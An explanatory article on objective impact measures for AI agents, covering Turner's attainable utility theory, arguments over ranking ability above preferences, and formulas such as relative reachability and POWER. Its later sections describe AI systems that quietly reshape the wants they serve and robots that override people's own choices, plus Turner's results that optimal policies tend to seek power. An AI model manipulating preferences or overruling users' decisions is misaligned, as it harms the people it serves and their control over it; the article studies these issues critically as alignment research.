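# Objective impact measures for AI agents: putting the ability to pursue goals above particular preferences

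## What objective impact means

An objective impact measure is a number for how much an event changes an agent's ability to pursue goals, whatever those goals are. The idea comes from AI safety research, where designers want a system to do its task without damaging things that nobody thought to mention in the instructions. Death, the standard example, ends the plans of a painter, a banker and a monk alike, so an observer can judge its impact to be large without knowing which of them has died.

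Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out the idea in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of illustrated essays published under his online name. The series starts with why some things seem like big deals to people and works towards a way of keeping powerful AI systems from causing catastrophes. It uses everyday words and cartoons to explain a theory based on reinforcement learning. Turner developed the project into a dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), in which he built a penalty on an agent's impact and proved theorems about why agents with very different goals tend to seek power.

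### Agents, rewards and value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program, a robot or, in a simplified model, a person. Researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

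A small example gives each of these something to refer to. A person stands in a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and wants to be in one of them. The state is where the person is. The actions are choosing A, choosing B and choosing C. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and they are all that differs between three versions of the hall:

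- In the reliable hall, every choice succeeds.
- In the locked hall, the door to C stays shut, while A and B work as before.
- In the unreliable hall, the person reaches the chosen room with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

The reward function represents the person's goal by assigning a number to each outcome. For a person who wants A, arriving in A earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the reward of 1 moves from A to C, the model describes a person with a different goal in the same building. Because the building and the goal are separate parts of the model, we can hold the building fixed and ask how well it serves many different goals.

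A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 after ten steps counts for about 0.35. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) and similar papers give two reasons for discounting: it favours near rewards over distant ones, and it keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9.

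The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) writes it as

v_π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s and acting by π.

For a person in the unreliable hall who wants A and has one move, the policy "choose A" has value 0.8 and "choose B" has value 0.1.

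### The robot, the distant planet and the asteroid

Turner's thought experiments begin with XYZ, a robot on the planet Pebblia. XYZ is a Pebblehoarder, one of a group of robots who believe collections of pebbles are morally valuable. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless, and the universe now seems empty to XYZ. Turner based the Pebblehoarders on the Pebblesorters of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and made them robots to emphasize how pointless the change looks to a human.

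People on Earth learn that someone is torturing human beings on Iniron, a distant planet, and they want to help. XYZ doesn't, because no pebbles are at stake. Even if XYZ were on Iniron, it would think first about how the news affected its own concerns.

Turner then imagines an asteroid hitting the Earth and asks how much this matters to a human on Earth, to XYZ on Earth, to a human visiting Pebblia and to XYZ at home on Pebblia. The asteroid is a disaster for both of those on Earth, including XYZ, which can't hoard pebbles if it is destroyed. The human on Pebblia grieves, but XYZ on Pebblia has no reason to mind.

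Turner uses these answers to divide impact into two parts. Value impact matters only to agents with particular goals, as the obsidian matters to Pebblehoarders and Iniron to humans. Objective impact matters to agents in general, as the asteroid does to anyone in its path. One event can have both kinds of impact. For example, a promotion gives an employee a position they happen to care about, along with money, which is useful for many goals.

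Impact also depends on what the agent expected. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) imagines people who have grown up knowing that the sun will explode. The explosion would not be news to them, but learning that it would not happen would be a big event. So impact is a difference between two situations, and someone has to choose which two to compare. This choice causes a good deal of trouble when a designer builds an impact measure into a machine.

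### Attainable utility

In *Attainable Utility Theory*, the essay that followed, Turner proposed a common explanation for the pebbles, the torture and the asteroid: people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. The quantity that changes is attainable utility, the expected value an agent can obtain for a given goal from its present situation.

TurnTrout (2019), in *The Gears of Impact*, identifies attainable utility with V*(s), the reinforcement learning symbol for the expected return from state s under the best available policy. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use the same definition and compute a separate function for each reward function R, so a situation has one attainable utility for each goal considered. V*_R(s) is the largest expected return, v_π(s), that any policy π achieves from state s when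 R supplies the rewards. The values below are for the three halls, with one move and a reward of 1 for reaching the wanted room.

| Goal | Reliable hall | Locked hall | Unreliable hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Be in B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Be in C | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the person starts in the reliable hall. If the door to C locks, a person who wants C loses everything and a person with either of the other two goals loses nothing, so this is a value impact. If the doors become unreliable instead, a person with any of the three goals loses 0.2. This is an objective impact over these three goals, but it is milder than the locked door for someone who wants C. The number of goals an impact affects and the amount it affects each one are separate quantities, and how a single score for the person's ability weighs them against each other depends on the formula chosen.

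The definition depends on what the agent could do, while people's feelings seem to depend on what they think they will do. Suppose someone in the unreliable hall wants A but always picks B out of habit. Attainable utility for A is 0.8, but this person should expect a reward of only 0.1. TurnTrout acknowledges this gap in a note to *The Gears of Impact*. On that account, felt impact resembles what reinforcement learning calls temporal-difference error: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the agent had predicted a moment earlier. The prediction concerns the agent's real future behaviour, including its mistakes. An impact measure built on V* therefore evaluates people as if they always chose the best action, and it will overrate options they would never find or use.

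Several readers objected to the definition. One gave the example of a taxi driver who does not mind where customers want to go. The address a customer gives completely changes the driver's next hour, and the reader thought this should count as impact. Turner replied that the driver has learned something without becoming any better or worse able to get what the driver wants. Another reader complained that the claim looked tautological. Turner agreed but said it needed stating, because almost all earlier writing on the subject had discussed changes to the environment and left out whether people could still get what they wanted.

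### Why not measure how much the world changes?

The obvious way to build an impact measure is to penalise the agent for changing the world, using some measure of distance between descriptions of the world before and after it acts. The stock example in this literature is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. Turner had earlier proposed a similar approach, which defined impact as a change in the identities of objects, but he came to think it was a mistake.

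The size of a physical change does not determine how much it matters. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach moves an enormous amount of matter but affects no one, while losing one's keys moves a few grams of metal and can ruin a day. When the sea covers a forest, deer become much less likely to survive and fish become more likely to, so the same change has opposite impacts on two kinds of agent. No single distance between the dry forest and the flooded one could represent both impacts. Turner concluded that impact happens to agents, and that a change in the world matters through its effects on them.

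Another argument concerns ontology, the kinds of thing a person takes the world to be made of. Someone who forgot all about atoms and molecules would presumably feel the same on receiving a $20,000 bonus, so the feeling does not seem to depend on a detailed description of the world. But people who take physics to heart sometimes go through a crisis in which love cannot exist because there are only particles. Turner recalls that the sense of what is a big deal becomes very uncertain during such a crisis and later returns to normal. The crisis should have this effect if the feeling tracks the ability to get what one wants, because the person becomes unsure what is worth wanting, but not if the feeling tracks the state of the world under some fixed description.

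The psychological evidence for this is thin. It comes from introspection, mostly Turner's own, along with that of about twenty people to whom he had shown the opening essays, and Turner acknowledged that some conclusions might hold only for people like him. One reader described an alien planet, long gone and beyond anyone's influence, whose joys and sufferings exactly cancelled. Its destruction still felt like a big deal to that reader but not to Turner, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Who was right about the feeling matters little for designing machines, because the examples of the stars and the keys are enough to show that a penalty on physical change would penalize harmless acts and miss some harmful ones.

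Turner proved that in a finite environment without randomness, the attainable utilities for all possible reward functions determine which states lead to which, up to relabelling. This layout in turn determines the attainable utilities. Reconstructing the layout requires only as many reward functions as there are states. Describing the environment by what an agent can achieve therefore preserves the same information as describing its layout, but the two descriptions differ in which changes come out as large.

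### Objective for whom, and for how many goals

"Objective" here means independent of the agent's goals, not of place, time or circumstances. If somebody finds $100 in the street, that is an objective impact on the finder, who can use the money for almost anything, but not on the rest of humanity. One reader pointed out, and Turner agreed, that even this depends on the setting, since banknotes would be worthless on Pebblia if its inhabitants trade in pebbles. Resources matter because of the future possibilities they open, and those vary with the surroundings, so a claim of objective impact must specify both an agent and a situation.

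The definition also needs a range of goals, but it is loose about how wide that range must be. Turner and colleagues give examples from a factory. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. A broken vase interferes with goals that involve vases. Damage to expensive machinery that can make many kinds of widget interferes with a much larger group of goals. These examples seem to differ only in degree, and a reader of the 2019 essay doubted that any robust line separates value impact from objective impact. It is unclear whether an event must affect half of all agents, a tenth, or one in ten thousand.

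Turner declined to set a cutoff and argued that one would rarely be needed. He thought natural events affect either a very small or a very large share of agents. Affecting a share in between would take something contrived, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal, written out in code, starts with a zero.

That seems too optimistic. In a maze with two one-way doors and half of the possible destinations beyond each, walking through either door cuts off half of the goals. Ordinary choices, such as choosing a career, work in much the same way. Another reader gave the example of winning a place on a doctoral programme at Berkeley. The stipend would help anyone, but most of the benefit lay in studying AI alignment and living near friends, which the reader likened to a $100 voucher for a games shop that the holder cannot pass on. In the locked hall example, shutting C affects one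 goal in three, but in a building with a hundred rooms it would affect one in a hundred, and the same locked door would change from a doubtful case to a clear case of value impact. The share depends on which goals the analyst lists and how heavily each one counts. It is better to treat objectivity as a matter of degree, relative to a stated set of goals.

Some events rank as the most impactful on nearly any list. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said this is because abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, since "if you die, you can't do either". He had no formal account of this in 2019, but his dissertation later gave one for a range of environments, in which most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open.

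"Most" allows for exceptions. An agent that wants its own destruction gains from the asteroid, and an agent that values all outcomes equally neither gains nor loses. If the indifferent agent receives the same reward c at every step, its attainable utility is c/(1 − γ) in every state. Turner set indifferent agents aside because they would hardly do anything, so nobody is likely to meet or build one, and because they should be very rare under any reasonable way of drawing goals at random.

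### From a description to a priority

A reader commenting on the essay that introduced the two kinds of impact summed up objective impact in a way that went well beyond the essay. The reader concluded that "individual sovereignty is more important than preference fulfillment", meaning that surviving and staying able to make one's own decisions and pursue one's goals matter more than getting the specific things one wants.

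This is not part of Turner's distinction, which sorts events by how many goals they affect and doesn't rank them by how bad they are. Losing the pebbles is a pure value impact, but for XYZ the loss is total, while finding $100 is an objective impact that matters little to most people in rich countries. Turning the reader's comment into a measure relies on three claims, and each needs its own support.

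The descriptive claim is that some events change an agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal it might have. Anyone with a model of the environment and a set of goals can check this by computing the utility the agent can attain for each goal before and after the event. Few people would dispute the claim for death, paralysis or imprisonment.

The evaluative claim, which can be called the "priority claim", is that an agent's ability deserves more weight than the satisfaction of its particular preferences. No computation settles this, so the judgment is left to the reader. Suppose a person who wants A is standing in the locked hall. They are certain to get A, so their preference is fully satisfied. Their ability is still reduced because they can't reach C, whether or not they ever think about it. In the unreliable hall, they could reach C again, but they would have a one-in-five chance of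 ending up in the wrong room. Defenders and critics of the priority claim disagree about whether anyone should accept that trade on the person's behalf.

The design claim, that developers should train AI systems to protect ability, does not depend on the priority claim. Turner and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that designers often write down the wrong reward function, and an agent that preserves its options for arbitrary goals will often preserve them for the right one too, without anyone having to specify it. Someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter could accept this whole argument. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) give another reason, arguing that aligning a system with what humans intend is not enough to make it safe. The design claim can also be false while the priority claim is true, if no formula captures ability well enough to train on, or if developers would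 not keep to the limits it set. Turner came to worry about the second possibility, telling AXRP in 2021 that he had become less hopeful about limiting the impact of very capable systems, because even if developers could set how much impact to allow, competing firms would each have a reason to allow a little more.

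## Deciding whether ability should outweigh preferences

Ability has instrumental value because it helps people get what they want. Some philosophers and economists think it also has intrinsic value, meaning it is worth having for its own sake. If ability has only instrumental value, an AI system that knows exactly what a person wants and can deliver it has little reason to keep the person's other options open. Intrinsic value would give the system a reason to do so even then, though perhaps a weak one.

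### Survival, uncertainty and changing goals

The shortest argument for putting ability above preferences starts from survival, which nearly every goal requires. A reader commenting on *Value Impact*, the essay in which Turner separated the two kinds of impact, traced objective impact to convergent instrumental goals. These are aims, such as staying alive and gathering resources, that help with almost any final goal, so very different agents share them.

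But a means gets its value from the ends it serves. For someone with many projects, survival is worth more than any one of them, because death would end them all. On this argument, survival can't be worth more than all the projects together, and for someone with a single overriding goal, the other projects add nothing to its value. If the person in the hall will only ever want A, locking the door to C takes away nothing they would use.

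Usually nobody knows that a person will only ever want A. Suppose a robot meets the person in the unreliable hall and believes with probability p that they want A. It can carry them to A, which always works and ends the choice, or leave them to choose. Carrying is worth 1 if they want A and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p. Leaving is worth 0.8, because the person knows which room they want and reaches it four times in five, whichever room it is. So the robot does better by leaving when p is below 0.8 and by carrying when p is above it.

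A robot with no idea which of the three rooms the person wants puts p at 1/3, and gains 0.47 by holding back. A robot with good evidence, at p = 0.95, loses 0.15 by holding back. The break-even point is the person's own success rate. If the doors worked 99% of the time, the robot would need to be more than 99% sure. If the person were confused and reached the right room only 40% of the time, the robot would need only a little over 40% confidence, so a robot following this calculation would most readily take decisions away from people who already manage badly. Repairing the doors would be better than either course, since it raises the person's own success rate to 1 and requires no guess about the goal.

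This supports giving ability more weight as the observer becomes less certain. It does not support always putting ability first, because the robot would then stand aside even at p = 1, and the person would lose 0.2 with no compensating benefit in the model. A designer might still want a fixed rule if robots misjudge how likely they are to be right. If a robot reports 95% confidence but guesses right only 70% of the time, the people it carries get 0.7 on average, which is less than they would get alone. But this is a reason to distrust the robot's estimates, and it would weaken as they improved.

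The robot may also know what the person wants today without knowing what they will want next month. Suppose it is certain that the person wants A today, that each day in the right room earns 1, and that after the first day there is a probability c that the person switches to another room for good. Ten days shut in A earn 10 − 9c on average. Choosing again each morning in the unreliable hall earns 8, which is better once c exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Over two days the threshold would be 0.4, so the same chance that the person's goal will change matters more when the robot's act lasts longer.

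Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that such changes are common. Hunger and arousal alter how patient people are and how they judge risk. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it comes within reach. Adolescents care a lot about novelty and their friends' approval, while older adults put more weight on close relationships. After a hard choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as layered, from passing wants at the bottom through practical goals and commitments tied to identity to abstract values at the top, such as security and benevolence, which are relatively persistent. An assistant that brings someone the dinner they asked for relies on a want that only has to last the evening, but one that settles where they will live for forty years has to rely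 on a prediction of what they will want.

### Capabilities, primary goods and the needs of an agent

Standard economics, much like the robot, values opportunities by their outcomes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrated this with a consumer's budget set, which is all the bundles of goods the consumer can afford. If every bundle except the best one became unavailable, standard theory would count the consumer as just as well off as before, despite having no choice left. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) thought economists accepted this too easily. He wanted them to separate how much freedom a person has from how much it adds to that person's well-being, and both from how much it should count in judging a society or an action. Shrinking the budget set reduces the consumer's freedom even if the loss does them no harm.

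Sen measures how people are doing by their capability, meaning what they are actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could have eaten. People can also lose capability when nobody interferes with them. Sen pointed to famines in which landless labourers and fishermen lost the means to get food, even though food was plentiful and nobody violated anyone's property rights. By that standard, a robot does not protect people's ability merely by keeping out of their way.

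Sen (1979) had already attacked satisfaction as a measure in *Equality of What?*, using the example of dividing income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Maximizing total utility gives the wizard more of the money. If utility rises with the square root of income, for example, the best division of 100 is 80 for the wizard and 20 for the disabled person, who then has less income as well as getting less utility from any given income. The case shows that the amount of satisfaction a person gets out of help is a poor guide to the strength of their claim to it. It does not show that ability outranks wants within a single life, because it concerns the division of income between people.

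The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), measured advantage by primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. An article in The New York Review of Books lists incomes, wealth, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect among them. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would be or what they would care about. He thought they would secure all-purpose means, for much the same reason that the robot should hold back when p is 1/3. But Rawls imposed this ignorance to make the choice fair, so it still applies after we learn what a particular person wants. He also held that, once a society is reasonably well off, no gain in wealth can justify a loss of basic liberty. This is probably the closest idea in political philosophy to the priority claim, although it ranks liberty above income and not above everything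 a person might want.

Sen thought it very unclear what people would choose behind such a veil, and he objected that the same goods are more useful to some people than to others. For example, if two people have identical keys to the hall, but there are steps up to C and one of them uses a wheelchair, only the other can get in.

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show from the nature of action that some goods take priority over others. Anyone who acts does so for a purpose they think worth pursuing. Nobody can act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth argued that agents must therefore claim a right to both, and must grant the same right to all other agents because the claim rests only on being an agent. He ranked goods by how much action depends on them, which puts life and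 bodily safety above most of the things people use them for.

Critics of Gewirth's argument have mostly attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. A climber may badly need a stranger's rope without having a right to it. Even without that step, the argument gives agents a reason to protect the conditions of action, but only up to the minimum that action requires. Death and many kinds of imprisonment fall below that minimum. The person in the locked hall is above it because they can still choose A or B and act on the choice, so the argument does not require opening C.

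### Ranking sets of options

Economists have also tried to state exactly when one set of options is better than another. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and a single item from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any part of it, and allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone. Someone might prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with just one of them, which would be odd if they already knew what they were going to order. Kreps proved that, given a further consistency condition, such a person behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set S is then

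V(S) = Σₖ max u_k(x), taking the best x in S for each possible taste k.

This sums the best attainable results over a range of goals, so it has the same form as a score that adds up attainable utilities. It also weakens the evidence for intrinsic value that comes from people liking to keep their options open, since on Kreps's account this can be ordinary prudence about wants they haven't discovered yet.

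Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, without using the person's preferences. They proposed three axioms: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none; two options offer more freedom than either one alone; and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more. The only ranking that satisfies these seemingly harmless axioms is a count of the options. For instance, {A} and {B} tie, so {A, C} and {B, C} must also tie. Repeating such steps makes all sets of equal size tie and puts every larger set above every smaller one.

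The next table scores four situations for a person who currently wants A. The middle column uses the formula from Kreps, divided by three, for someone who is equally likely to want each room later.

| Situation | Value for the goal of being in A | Average over three possible tastes | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable hall | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Locked hall | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Unreliable hall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |
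| Carried to A | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

Counting gives the reliable and unreliable halls the same score. The count also rises if someone hangs a curtain across C and calls it two rooms, and a dangerous room counts as much as any other. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle naive. Fixing it requires deciding which differences between options matter and which options are worth having, and those judgments depend on goals. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to treat ability as entirely separate from preferences and rank it above them.

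### What people pay to keep a decision

If people value choosing for its own sake, they should be willing to give up money to keep a decision that they could profitably hand over. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested this in the laboratory. They paired subjects as principals and agents. Whoever held the decision right picked a project and a level of effort, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control and delegating.

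Keeping the decision and delegating it each amount to a lottery over payments. Later in the session, the experimenters offered principals the same lotteries with no decision right attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. On average over ten versions of the game, principals valued the delegation lottery about 17% more highly. They would have valued the two equally if they had cared only about money, so they had been accepting worse lotteries in order to stay in charge. A large majority of subjects showed some preference for staying in charge.

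*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in which both French and Japanese subjects placed a significant intrinsic value on decision rights. It compares three possible motives, the desires for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance, and finds that only self-reliance had a significant effect. This supports putting ability above preferences less than it seems to. Someone with a robot that opens any door on request has a great deal of ability, in the sense of what they could achieve, but may have lost the self-reliance that the subjects valued.

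As an illustration, we can apply the 17% premium to the hall example. It raises the value of leaving the person alone from 0.8 to about 0.94, so the robot should carry them only when it is more than 94% sure, which is still possible. Only a premium of at least 25% would justify never carrying anyone. A taste for deciding is itself a preference, so a system that tried only to satisfy preferences would already have reason to respect it. The experiments used modest sums and decisions that lasted minutes, so they are weak evidence of how much people would give up to keep control of their medical care or their work.

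### Systems that change the wants they serve

So far the robot has had to find out what the person wants, but it may also change what they want, which is more troubling. Mitelut and colleagues argue that a system aligned with human intent, meaning one that does what people intend or would approve of, will tend to deplete their agency even if it is truthful and understands them perfectly. Simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so a system that optimizes for approval has an incentive to simplify what people want. People might not notice this change. According to one leading theory, a person feels in control when an action's result matches the brain's prediction, and this match does not depend on where the goal came from.

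They support the argument with simulations of a person choosing repeatedly among four options with the same average payoff. In the simplest version, one option always pays 1 and the others pay 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. The person picks at random, and an AI system estimates the value of each option from the results. Across ten runs of 10,000 choices each, the system rated these equally valuable options best an average of 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

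Next, they let the person's valuation of each option drift at random, and the person kept using all four about equally. Then they added an AI system that slightly raised the value of whichever option it judged best. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps one option came to dominate. Basing the system's advice on the person's original values slowed this but did not stop it. A hard limit on how far the system could shift any value kept the other options in use.

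The result depends heavily on the set-up, because steady pushes in one direction add up while random ones largely cancel. It doesn't measure how strongly real systems push. But it clearly shows a problem with using satisfaction as a measure, because the person's total reward was higher with the AI system than without it. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) makes a related complaint about theories of well-being that count satisfied desires, since people can raise the count by learning to want things that are easy to get.

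But a measure of ability could miss the problem too, because none of the options in the simulation disappeared. In the hall, this would be like a person losing all interest in B and C while both doors still open. Attainable utility for each of the three goals would be unchanged. Systems shape preferences, which is a good reason to distrust satisfaction and a reason to keep options open in case the old wants come back, but keeping options open isn't enough to protect the process by which people form their goals.

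Mitelut and colleagues propose adding a separate term for agency to the system's objective. They define a person's freedom as F = Σ f(gᵢ), where f(gᵢ) combines how much goal i would contribute to long-term well-being with how well the person could achieve that goal. In this sum, large gains on some goals could offset the complete loss of others, so they multiply the term for any goal that an action damages by a factor ζ.

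This correction fails in the case that prompted it. If f is 0 for a goal that has become unreachable, multiplying it by ζ makes no difference. If the values of f are the attainable utilities in the hall and ζ is 0.5, locking C leaves a score of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while making all three doors unreliable leaves 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Without ζ, the unreliable hall would have scored higher, at 2.4, so the correction makes wiping out one goal score better than slightly damaging three. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each drop would avoid the error, since the drops total 1 for the locked door and 0.6 for the unreliable doors.

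Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how systems influence people's preferences. They ask that preferences develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, well informed, and within limits on manipulation, and that leave people empowered under uncertainty. Ability is one of these five conditions. They also argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, since any design makes some actions easier and others harder. If that is right, designers can't avoid the problem by trying to build a robot that doesn't affect what people want.

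### What the priority claim has to answer

A measure of ability built from attainable utilities only adds up how well a person could satisfy wants they might have, so Turner's theory does not establish that ability should rank above preferences. Ranking it there would let those possible wants count against the want the person actually has.

Suppose the person wants A, and we compare the locked hall with the unreliable hall by giving weight w to that goal and 1 − w to the average over all three rooms. The locked hall scores w + (1 − w) × 2/3 and the unreliable hall scores 0.8, so the unreliable hall wins only if w is below 0.4. A defender of the priority claim can say that w is the observer's confidence that the person will keep wanting A, with an even chance of each room if they don't. This can justify a low w in some cases, but it gives up the priority claim, because ability is then a proxy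 for preferences that nobody knows yet. Anyone who would still choose the unreliable hall while certain that the person will always want A needs to argue that ability matters in itself.

People also risk their lives for particular ends, as when parents run into burning houses or reporters go to wars. If survival always mattered more than getting specific things, they would all be making a mistake. Raibley discusses a theory of welfare on which they may not be. It holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they realize, through their own activity, the things they care about and identify with, and that the most important of these count most. A life saved by abandoning what the person cared about most could then be a worse life. But the theory seems to make self-sacrifice impossible, because dying for a cause realizes a value and so looks like a benefit to the person who dies. Raibley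 responds by also counting the rest of a person's agency, including drives and emotional responses that don't follow from their values, so that someone can do what they value most and still lose a great deal.

The best defense of the priority claim is to limit it to what others may do. A parent may run into a fire to save their child, but a robot may not throw the parent in to save the child, however sure it is that the parent would have gone. The limited claim is plausible, but it is now a rule about who decides, which could be right even if ability had no special value. The requirement that people realize their values through their own activity also supports such a rule. On that view, being carried to A is worth less than walking there, which fits the finding about self-reliance.

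Commitments are a problem because people sometimes close off options on purpose. Suppose the person in the reliable hall wants A, but room C contains whisky, and they expect to give in with probability 0.3 if the door stays open. Locking C raises their chance of ending up in A from 0.7 to 1. This contradicts the assumption in Kreps that a larger set is never worse. Attainable utility also gives the wrong answer, because it assumes the person follows the best policy and never touches the whisky, so the lock appears only to remove an option. People who marry, make promises or open savings accounts with withdrawal penalties also give up options to gain something they couldn't have while keeping them.

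A defender can answer that making a binding commitment is itself an ability, which people lack in a building without locks. The goal set should then include goals such as staying sober for a year, and the model should use the person's likely behaviour instead of their ideal behaviour. This handles the whisky example, but it requires choosing between two of the person's own preferences. At nine in the evening they may want the door open and say so. To count the lock as a gain, an analyst has to treat the standing wish for sobriety, rather than the evening's wish to drink, as what the person really wants, and the size of the option set can't settle that choice.

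Paternalism is the most serious difficulty for an AI system that puts ability above preferences. A robot that refuses to lock door C because locking it would reduce the person's options is protecting their ability against their own decision. Mitelut and colleagues come close to accepting such paternalism. They argue that AI systems must increasingly take over from humans in judging how actions affect agency. They also think it feasible that safe systems that selected people's goals for them would do more for human well-being than systems pursuing goals that people had chosen. Someone living under such a system might keep all their options but have no say over whether to keep them.

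The comment that inspired the priority claim used the phrase "individual sovereignty", which could mean having many options or having the final say. A forum post, *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, takes the second view of autonomy. It describes a young man who wants to leave a traditional community where everyone else wants him to stay. On this view, his preference is decisive because it concerns his own life, and the others' wishes about how he should live carry no weight, however many people share them. The post also considers deferring to imprudent choices, such as putting a weak present want ahead of a strong future one. Autonomy in this sense gives decisive weight to people's preferences about their own lives, so it would require the robot to lock the door when asked.

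The two views agree in most of the cases that worry AI safety researchers, where a system reduces people's options without being asked. They conflict when a person asks for the reduction. A reasonable compromise is to protect ability by default and let people waive the protection. The waiver would need conditions, and other institutions already apply some. Kanwal and Tran note that doctors distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, and that public health campaigns treat a smoker's wants as partly the product of addiction and misinformation.

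An AI system may also have influenced the request it receives. If the robot asks whether the person would like to be carried to A and they say yes, p rises close to 1 and the calculation favours carrying them. But if the robot has spent the past month nudging them towards A, their yes is weaker evidence of what they would have wanted without the nudging, and the robot is badly placed to judge how much weaker. The more a system has influenced what someone wants, the more reason there is to keep their other options open and to have somebody else ask what they want.

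## Choosing a formula for ability

Before a system can protect people's ability, its designers need a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which give different results even in simple cases such as the locked and unreliable halls.

To compare the formulas, we use the same three goals as before (being in A, B or C), allow the person one move, and ignore discounting except where it matters. We also need to assume the person always ends up in a room, so someone who tries C in the locked hall and finds it shut goes to A or B instead.

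### Reachability of states

One way to measure ability is to look at which states an agent can still get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor. If the agent never arrives, the term counts as 0. When γ is 1, delay costs nothing and R is the best available probability of ever arriving.

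In the halls, a room's reachability equals the attainable utility for being in it, so the averages over the three rooms are again 1 for the reliable hall, 0.67 for the locked hall and 0.8 for the unreliable hall. If the person could keep trying, with the same odds each time, every room in the unreliable hall would have a reachability of 1 at γ = 1, and the average would not reflect the unreliable doors. At γ = 0.9, the average would be about 0.88, compared with 0.9 in the reliable hall, because the extra attempts take time.

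An agent that breaks a vase can never return to the state in which the vase was whole. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to its old state is therefore the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by averaging the loss of reachability over all states, so the penalty grows with the loss.

The average still behaves oddly. Suppose a room holds ten vases, and a state records which of them are whole. Someone who starts with ten whole vases can reach all 1,024 combinations by breaking different sets of them. Breaking one vase leaves 512 reachable combinations, an average loss of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25 to the loss, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. The logarithm of the number of reachable states does better here because it falls by one bit for each broken vase.

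Reachability suits goals of being in a particular state. It can't represent wanting to spend mornings in A and afternoons in B, or wanting B slightly less than A. It also weights every state equally, including the many that nobody wants.

### Average attainable utility

Reward functions can express these other goals, so a natural next step is to average attainable utility over many reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They found two faults in the plain average. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure, which they call POWER, is

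POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

The expectation is over reward functions R drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a reward for a single step.

Suppose the person in the reliable hall stays forever in the room they reach and earns 1 at every step if it is the room they want. With γ at 0.9, the discounted rewards add up to 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. POWER therefore gives all three halls the same averages as before, whatever the value of γ.

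These figures assume that people want one room and don't care about the others. Turner and colleagues also use a distribution in which the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER is then 0.75 in the reliable hall, 0.667 in the locked hall and 0.675 in the unreliable hall. With the same doors, the locked hall now scores almost as high as the unreliable hall, because a person who can't have their favourite room can usually get some reward from their second choice.

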